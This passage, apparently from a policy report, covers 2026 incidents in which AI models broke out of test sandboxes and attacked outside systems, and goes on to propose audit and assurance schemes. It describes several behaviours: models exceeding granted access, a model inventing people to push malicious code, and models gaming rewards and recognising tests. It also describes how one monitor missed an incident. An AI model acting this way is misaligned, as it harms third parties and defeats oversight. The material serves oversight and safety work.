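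The failure is striking because Anthropic had been working hard on security. In April it made hardening its defences a company-wide priority and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Staff generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards, and the company had relied mostly on one safeguard, the setup of the test environment.

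Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to break out before the action runs, ends the task, and alerts a human. Partners must now verify before every test that the environment is sealed, and confirm that the task is solvable. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a false statement like "You do not have internet access" can lead a model to treat whatever it finds online as part of the exercise.

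### AISI's test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access because it wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with them, and because they needed to download tools. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

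The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A control can become inadequate this way even if nobody changes it. AISI also found that faulty instructions had led the models in some runs to treat the task as having no legitimate solution, though they also misbehaved in other runs with correct instructions.

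### Meta, Google and government websites

Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models left test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge, according to a Chinese news report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). CNN reported Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and the Indian Express reported Google's in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). At both companies, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, the boundary around the test was the control that should have prevented the intrusion. These cases make it harder to blame the failures on one company's carelessness, but they add little to the explanation of why such boundaries fail.

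OpenAI had further incidents. In June, its models entered Australian government websites, including a Medicare data portal, during training and evaluation. They did not access individuals' medical records. According to the headline of Forlini's *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the breach for months. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that Australian officials heard of it almost three months after it happened. Legal duties to report incidents are meant to shorten such delays, but companies can only report incidents they have noticed. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the breach and the company's handling of it. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had interacted unexpectedly with several US government websites,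 according to Associated Press' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in new* (2026). On 2 October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported one more Australian case.

### The warnings from OpenAI's staff

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which cites the emails, reports that the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible for the models to be released on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols in response, according to Business Standard's reprint of the article. Independent researchers also told the Times that OpenAI at first disregarded their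 reports of security flaws.

An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly when researchers report a flaw. According to 杨, he also accepted that OpenAI needs to improve its security faster and said it had slowed some of its AI research.

The two employees spoke anonymously, and their emails don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. But OpenAI has since made a similar claim, that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm a day before the breach. If that is true, the gap the employees described probably mattered.

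Other staff have made broader complaints. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some employees raised security concerns before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. According to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's risk framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 model releases, resigned and wrote that the company had rushed from one launch to the next without the careful controls he thought it needed. In October, three former employees alleged that OpenAI had fired them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. The company denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whoever is right, a public dispute like this is likely to make other employees hesitate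 to report problems through internal channels.

### The case for relying on operational controls

The case for operational controls is that a developer can act faster than any outsider, knows its systems better and can step in before harm occurs. The incidents support the first of these claims, at least once someone has noticed the problem. AISI contained its incident in an hour. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts in its review. Shortly after OpenAI began investigating the alert of 19 July, it stopped the test that had led to the attack. A regulator or visiting auditor could hardly have acted as quickly. Noticing the problems took much longer, from three days to seven months.

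Developers' records also helped show what had happened. Hugging Face detected its attacker but, according to The Decoder, could describe it only as an "autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI had the logs that identified the models. Two of the companies that Claude broke into would probably never have known about the break-ins without Anthropic's transcripts.

Showing that controls prevent harm is harder, because a control that works usually leaves nothing to report. Anthropic has published two examples. In February it discarded three days of training on the model Mythos Preview, which had been learning to fool its reward system and had begun writing notes to a reviewer even on tasks that had no reviewer. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty, and reinstated those only after staff had fixed them.

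Anthropic then tested whether this kind of quality control makes a difference. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, and in simulations that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. The company ran this experiment on its own models, and simulations may not predict real behaviour, but the experiment allows a comparison with and without a control that the incidents don't. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings about flawed tasks, so some flawed tasks got through.

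Nobody can work out from the public record how often operational controls fail. Anthropic's first three incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, but that rate is low partly because most of those runs may never have tested the barrier. At AISI, models went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12, a rate that is high partly because AISI had left the internet open and set a hard task. Neither figure includes tests that a developer cancelled in time or intrusions that nobody has discovered.

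The incidents are also weak evidence of how well companies protect the public from released models, since the testers had turned those protections off. Anthropic found that the filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. These results come from the companies' own reruns, but they suggest that the weak point was internal testing, which outsiders rarely see.

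### The case against

Commercial pressure is the most obvious explanation, and the executives' reply to the two OpenAI employees is a very direct example of it. But it can't be the whole explanation, because AISI has no products to launch and still left its models on the open internet without adequate monitoring. Commercial pressure can also push a company towards caution after a failure. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

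Untested assumptions explain more of the cases. OpenAI assumed that a server for installing software could not be used as a way out. Anthropic and Irregular assumed that the connection was closed, which someone could have checked in minutes. AISI assumed that a risk it had accepted for weaker models was still acceptable. These are ordinary mistakes, but they are often hard for the people who make them to notice, because people tend not to recognize an assumption that everyone on their team shares.

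The models' own judgement was also unreliable. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failures and accepted that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning the Mythos 5 incident from various points with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the setting was real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on with its task.

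Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise and attacked it. It attacked much less often in reruns that included clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the incident, the model continued in most of the attempts.

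A model's belief that its setting is simulated weakens monitoring as well as the model's own restraint. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, and those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated and no real harm was occurring. Controls that depend on a model's own account of events can fail when that account is wrong.

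Newer models did better in Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is unclear what they would do in a real setting. Auditors, as much as developers, have difficulty testing a model that suspects it is being tested.

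The last objection is that nobody outside the company checks these controls. The way the incidents came to light supports this objection fairly strongly. Anthropic looked for its first three cases only because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, although it had held the transcripts for up to three months. It found its fourth only because it was preparing to let an outside party look at its records. OpenAI's own alarm led it to its models' misbehaviour, but it needed Hugging Face's evidence to confirm what the models had done. AISI, by contrast, found its problem without outside help.

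## What does an external audit examine, and how much confidence can it give?

An external audit brings in people who don't share a company's assumptions, such as Anthropic's belief that its test environments had no internet connection. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

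### Why auditors look at the whole company

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can make an abstraction error, which means being right about one model but wrong about the company that made it. A developer has many models, including research versions and versions for particular customers, and the one it shows to auditors may be the best behaved. It may also loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit, so customers use something the auditors never tested. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm once other software lets it use tools and work unsupervised for hours. Finally, a company may protect its public product well but leave the systems that store its model weights exposed.

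Lead auditors therefore need evidence about computing hardware and governance as well as about models and the software around them. A company that can't account for the use of its chips may have trained a model it hasn't disclosed, or may not know what its staff are doing. Evidence about governance helps auditors decide how far to trust the other evidence, since a test report deserves less trust if its author was under pressure to approve the launch.

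### The steps of an audit

The auditors and the company first agree on a scope, which they write into a contract. A hypothetical developer might claim that "models under test cannot reach outside networks". "Models under test" may or may not include tests that a contractor runs, and "outside networks" may mean only the internet or also the rest of the company's own network. The second distinction matters in practice, since OpenAI's models got online in July through an internal server. A company can keep a narrow promise while the real risk falls outside it, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope as they learn more.

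Next, the auditors write down what evidence would support the claim and what would count against it. In this case, they might require that every test environment blocks outgoing traffic by default and that staff check the block before each run. Ideally, they register these criteria before they see any results, so that they can't change them to fit the results.

Auditors need access to the relevant systems, records and people. If a company refuses a request without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Otherwise the company could protect itself by withholding whatever looked worst.

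Once auditors have access, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether the results match, and they run private tests that the company hasn't seen. The company should promise not to keep the private test questions or train on them. Auditors can also plant distinctive text among the questions. If a later model reproduces that text, the company has probably trained on the test. Auditors also have to confirm that they are testing the model that customers or staff use.

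Interviews show whether people follow the written procedures, which auditors can't learn from policy documents alone. For example, an engineer may explain that the network check takes an hour and that everyone skips it before a deadline.

The company then sees the draft findings and can correct factual errors or supply missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues want its responses on record, so that readers can see what it objected to and how the auditors replied. An arbitrator can settle any remaining disputes. Companies can also fix problems before the auditors publish. That is good for safety, but it means a company with a clean final report may have been in worse shape when the audit began. Readers would learn more if the report listed what the company had to fix.

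The audit report should give the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. The board and senior executives get the full text. The public may get only a summary, with a statement from the auditors that the summary is fair.

An audit report also has to account for what the auditors could not see. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends separating what passed, what failed and what the assessors could not judge for lack of information. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that gives inadequate access the lowest of four ratings, below failure to meet basic industry expectations. If the auditors can't rate one part of the system, the whole system gets the lowest rating. This gives companies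 a strong reason to open their records, but a company facing a bad result could withhold one file to get a headline rating of "inadequate access" instead of "lack of compliance". The scheme also rates each stage of the work separately, so a careful reader could still find the failure, but it would be more obvious in a report that separated failures from what could not be judged.

Finally, the auditors decide when their conclusion expires. They list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the network settings, and the kinds of change that would require a new review. If the company moves its tests to a new data centre, the finding about outside networks should lapse automatically.

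### Four levels of assurance

Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance to tell readers how much to rely on a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for the same purpose. Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but would probably miss deliberate deception. The two higher levels are designed to catch deception as well.

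| Level | Access | Reliance on company statements | Scope | Time | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Heavy | One system and the decisions about it | A few weeks to a few months | Achievable; early pilots complete |
| 2, moderate | Partial view of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff from several departments | Moderate; most conclusions rest on direct evidence, but auditors assume that the company is honest | One or more systems, and company practices in the areas sampled | Months, at least | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
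| 3, high | Full view of all models; training data; continuous monitoring; any relevant record or employee | Low; auditors assume that their monitoring works | All company activities | Several years | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Close to none | The whole company, including anything it may be hiding | Continuous | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

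The fourth level comes from arms control, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

### One claim at three levels

At level 1, the auditors of the invented company would read its description of the test environment, interview the person in charge, and get a signed statement that the environment has no outside connection. Because they can send the model requests, they could also test how good it is at breaking out of a practice network they had set up. They could conclude that the written design has no route out and that the company's documents agree with each other, but not that engineers had built the environment as designed. Anthropic and its partner might well have passed an audit like this, since both believed that the connection was closed.

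Level 2 auditors would take months and rely mainly on what they saw themselves. They would try to contact an outside server from inside a sample of test environments. This takes minutes and would have exposed Anthropic's open connection if the sample had included one of the affected environments. They would also read records of past incidents and ask the staff on duty how they had responded. At OpenAI, they would have learned from the records from May to early July that models had already used the internal server to get online. The auditors could conclude that the environments they examined blocked outside traffic when tested, and could report whether staff followed the rules, but they would have to assume that the company's other environments were similar.

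How good that assumption is depends on what the auditors sample. Anthropic's first three incidents occurred in six of 141,006 test runs. Auditors who read the transcripts of 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. For an even chance, they would have had to read about 15,400. Randomly sampling transcripts is therefore a poor way to find rare events. Testing the barrier directly is much better, as is having software search every transcript, which Anthropic eventually did.

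A level 3 audit would run for years. The auditors could examine any system and would receive automatic records of network traffic and changes to settings, so they would learn of a newly opened connection soon after it appeared. If the monitoring worked, they could conclude that no model under test had reached an outside network during the period. They still could not confirm a claim that the models cannot reach one. OpenAI's models escaped through flaws that nobody knew about, and Brundage and colleagues accept that level 3 auditors can miss unknown weaknesses in widely used software, as well as very sophisticated deception. An honest auditor would ask the company to make a weaker claim, such as that its models have not reached an outside network and that it would find out within minutes if they did.

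### Why level 1 now and level 2 soon

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI because it was the best that outside assessors had achieved by then, so companies could adopt it immediately. They want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon afterwards. They suggest that this group might include, for example, any company that in the past year had a system no more than three months behind the best.

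The argument for level 2 is that the most capable systems pose the greatest risks, and that this is the first level at which auditors look at the company more broadly and don't rely mainly on what it tells them. The argument against going higher immediately is that nobody yet knows how to do it. Cost matters too. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

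Level 1 is a reasonable starting point mainly because it is feasible. Brundage and colleagues concede that it would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. The incidents of 2026, which happened or came to light after their proposal, strengthen the case for level 2. Those incidents took place in internal tests, and a level 1 auditor sees very little of those tests.

The expected date for level 2 has passed. In 2026, outside evaluators worked inside Anthropic for three weeks and inside OpenAI for six days (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Both visits gave the evaluators a view of internal systems that level 1 doesn't require, but they were too short and too narrow to reach level 2.

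### What different kinds of access reveal

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, divides access to a model into three grades. With *black-box* access, auditors see only the model's answers to their requests and basic documentation. This is enough to discover that a model will help with fraud if someone phrases the request cleverly.

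*Grey-box* access also gives auditors a partial view of the model's inner workings. They may see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, which can show that it came close to complying with a request it refused. They may also be able to train the model further. If a little extra training makes it produce working attack code, the model already had that ability and earlier training had only suppressed it.

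With *white-box* access, auditors can examine everything, including the model's weights, its internal activity as it runs, its training data and the developer's records. They can search the training data for the answers to a safety test, or look inside the model for signs that it is lying.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued against relying on queries alone in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). According to a summary by Hurel and colleagues, auditors who can only send queries can try a limited number, and their own biases shape which ones they choose. They may also misjudge why a model gave an answer, because they lack important information about its design. Casper and colleagues concluded that a rigorous audit may require white-box access as well as information about training and safety filters.

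Later experiments suggest that they were right for some purposes. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and gave each one of three tasks. They varied how much access each network had to a model's internals, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access to the model. The second task was to detect whether a developer was cheating by reporting the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor had asked. Access to the model's internals was decisive for this. The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to one internal layer helped a lot,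 and access to more layers added little. On kinds of lies that the auditing networks had not trained on, deeper access did not always help, but a larger network did.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another, so a company that won't show a model's internals could offer more queries instead. That seems sensible for questions like the first one. But worries about catastrophic risk often involve deception, by the developer or by the model, and in the two tasks that involved deception, no number of queries fully made up for lack of access to the internals. The evidence is limited, because two of the three tasks used very small models and a better auditing method might need less access.

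Access to a model, at any level, doesn't show auditors how the company uses it. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who work through an external interface can't see whether staff respond to alarms or what an AI agent has permission to do on the company's network. These were the weak points in 2026. To assess them, auditors need incident reports, decision logs and, above all, conversations with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors "need access to people, primarily" and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none.

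Interviews are also limited, because staff can explain only what they understand. This may become a serious problem as AI systems do more of the research at these companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that no existing audit scheme would check whether the people involved understand their own systems.

### Giving access without leaking secrets

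Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access, since it can create another place from which a model could be stolen or leaked. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, was soon on a public file-sharing network.

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and rated each kind of access to a model against a list of threats. They found none entirely safe. Even someone who can only send queries may be able to collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. Stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after an audit ends, make every other threat worse. The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and Google supported the project. Developers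 benefit if people take these risks seriously, but Hurel and colleagues use them to argue for better-protected access rather than less access.

Most of the protections it recommends are standard in computer security. Auditors might work in an environment that prevents them from exporting data, logs each session and closes accounts automatically. For model weights, developers can use *secure enclaves*, protected areas of a computer chip that keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. Companies can screen auditors beforehand and require them by contract to destroy data afterwards. Hurel and colleagues also want the industry to agree on common terms for levels of access, set shared rules for granting and withdrawing it, and learn from security incidents as they occur.

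Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a company that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that runs a test inside a secure enclave, so that neither side sees the other's secrets, but so far only with small models that were not in live use. A low-tech alternative is for auditors to work in the company's offices on its equipment, although this does not hide their tests from the company. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site allows both deeper access and tighter security, because the most sensitive material never leaves the building.

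### When tests miss what a model can do

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. The testers may have asked in the wrong way, given up too early or used poor tools. Penetration testers, who try to break into computer systems with the owner's permission, have the same problem. If they fail, a better-funded attacker might still succeed.

Auditors can make a negative result more convincing by testing versions of a model without safeguards, giving it better tools and more time, and training it further to bring out hidden abilities. At level 2 they would also look for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly. Nobody can say how much more convincing these steps make the result. Auditors can still conclude only that they did not find an ability, and readers need to know how hard they looked. A level 1 audit can miss any ability that takes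 sophisticated methods to bring out.

### When models recognise a test

A model can pass an audit even if it behaves well only when it detects a test. In August 2026, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce reported that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. According to Krywko, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. When the user seemed to work for an AI lab, the models tended to give more cautious answers and to reason longer and more critically. The effects were small on average, but they would make audit results look too favourable if models treat auditors like lab staff.

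The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Newer models' reasoning no longer shows this, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it has no indication that it is being watched, for instance in ordinary use. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. Records of real use show how a model behaves when nothing prompts it to be careful, but auditors need to find out whether a model would attack a power station before it does so.

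Access to the model's internals may help, because auditors would not have to depend on what it writes. Goyal and colleagues' results on lie detection are mildly encouraging, though they also cite earlier work in which detectors with access to a model's internals did only slightly better than those without. The possibility that a model could undermine its own audit is the technical objection to audits with the weakest reply. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could scheme in very sophisticated ways to do this. Those months have passed, and Anthropic's newer models have already recognised a rerun of one of the company's incidents as a simulation.

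### When conclusions go out of date

Once an audit finding expires, readers have nothing to rely on until the next review. To limit these gaps, it makes sense to audit different things at different intervals. A company's culture and decision-making change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new training run, a release or an incident should trigger its own review. For settings that change daily, Brundage and colleagues want automatic monitoring that raises an alarm when a system departs from what the auditors approved.

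Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. This would help a great deal with outdated findings, but it requires long-term access, which companies are slower to give. Someone also has to decide which changes to a model are large enough to invalidate its last audit. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it affects their opinion, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI, such as a given increase in a model's capabilities. If the threshold is too low, every minor update will invalidate the audit, and if it is too high, the certificate will remain valid after the system has changed substantially.

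### When nobody agrees on the standard

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outside assessors should work, what they should cover, or how they should disclose results. An auditor can always check whether a company follows the law and keeps its own promises. But many of the laws require a company to have a safety policy without requiring that the policy be good, so under those laws the company decides how demanding the audit is.

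Some evaluators have adopted a voluntary checklist that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and openness. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that the checklist covers access to AI systems, data and documents, but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who build the systems. An evaluator could therefore meet every condition and still be unable to discover that a company ignores its alarms.

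Writing a stricter standard is risky while the field is changing so quickly, because companies will aim for whatever the standard measures, and a detailed list of tests could be obsolete within months. But if the standard is vague, companies can look for the auditor who reads it most generously. Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals of an audit and letting the methods change. They also suggest checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If two competent teams examined the same network records and disagreed about whether models could get out, a customer would have little reason to rely on either.

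## What can outside assessors see and publish at AI companies today?

Until recently, outside assessors often saw a frontier model only shortly before its release. OpenAI has let independent teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of skills such as hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. Apollo Research tests whether models covertly act against their developers. Its list of work, *Scheming research*, includes a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which Apollo looked for strategic deception and sabotage and compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and pre-release versions.

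Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but the incidents of 2026 support it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. Outsiders who work inside a developer with this kind of access are called *embedded assessors*.

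### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors.

METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only within categories of sensitive information that it has defined in advance. It also decides whether a passage belongs in one of those categories, so this limit depends partly on how narrowly Anthropic interprets them.

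Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture have less access than the evaluator METR and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The point about authority is right, since bank examiners work for a government, while METR can only publish and hope that somebody acts. But Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the right to publish without a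 veto gives METR some influence.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme has four assessors, each with a separate task.

Apollo Research has the most clearly defined project. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. These are good claims to test because evidence could disprove each one.

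METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including anything the company's own tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, which seems a fair description.

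Mowshowitz also concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about its own part, describing its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

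OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. The principles for outside assessors that it had already published in September included time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense when a report describes an exploitable security hole, but less so when the finding is that staff ignore alarms.

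The agreements also give the assessors some protection. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo and Transluce can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI, it can take the dispute to the company's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

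Transluce's most serious restriction is that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. An internal research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar tendencies in another internal model, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

| Assessor | Access | Scope | Right to publish | Payment | Duration and ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
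| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Risk assessments | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions within set categories | None for its August–October assessment, apart from free use of models | Ongoing; Anthropic can revoke it, according to Gyges |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; test results; monitoring systems; approved staff | Whether models subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Unclear | Four months |
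| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in that run; preliminary agreement on a second study, of monitoring | Publishes independently, subject to redactions and delays | Unclear | Agreed one assessment at a time |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning; selected internal tests; past transcripts | Quality of internal alignment tests | Editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions, and no results on internal-only models | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |
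| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Will publish some findings; main audience is OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |

A company with a fixed-term agreement can get rid of an inconvenient assessor by declining to renew. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with broader access but have not settled the details, and Transluce will be writing its first report in the meantime.

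### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google and Meta have given outside assessors access at least once, when they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw reasoning. The assessment window lasted four weeks. Except where the report noted otherwise, METR found that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

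The pilot shows that rival companies can agree to take part in the same exercise, which makes it easier to compare them. But neither Google nor Meta is known to have a continuing arrangement like those at Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, did not take part in the pilot and has no publicly known arrangement of this kind.

### A review that agreed with the conclusion but not the evidence

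METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the report and further evidence in writing and in conversation. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, after reading an unredacted copy.

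A review from May is more informative because METR found serious problems. Anthropic had argued in a February report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) examined whether the evidence supported this conclusion. It had material for the new review and evidence from its previous one. According to METR, the earlier evidence included five passages missing from the public version of that report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

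METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the survey had a small sample, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. More fundamentally, it had not accounted for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of that research.

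METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was true would have approved the report, and Anthropic might then have used the same weak method on a more dangerous model.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version and wrote a second review to cover the planned changes. Anthropic's next report, in August, included an estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic may have included it in response to METR's main criticism, but its own threshold for automated research also gave it a reason to make the estimate.

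### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

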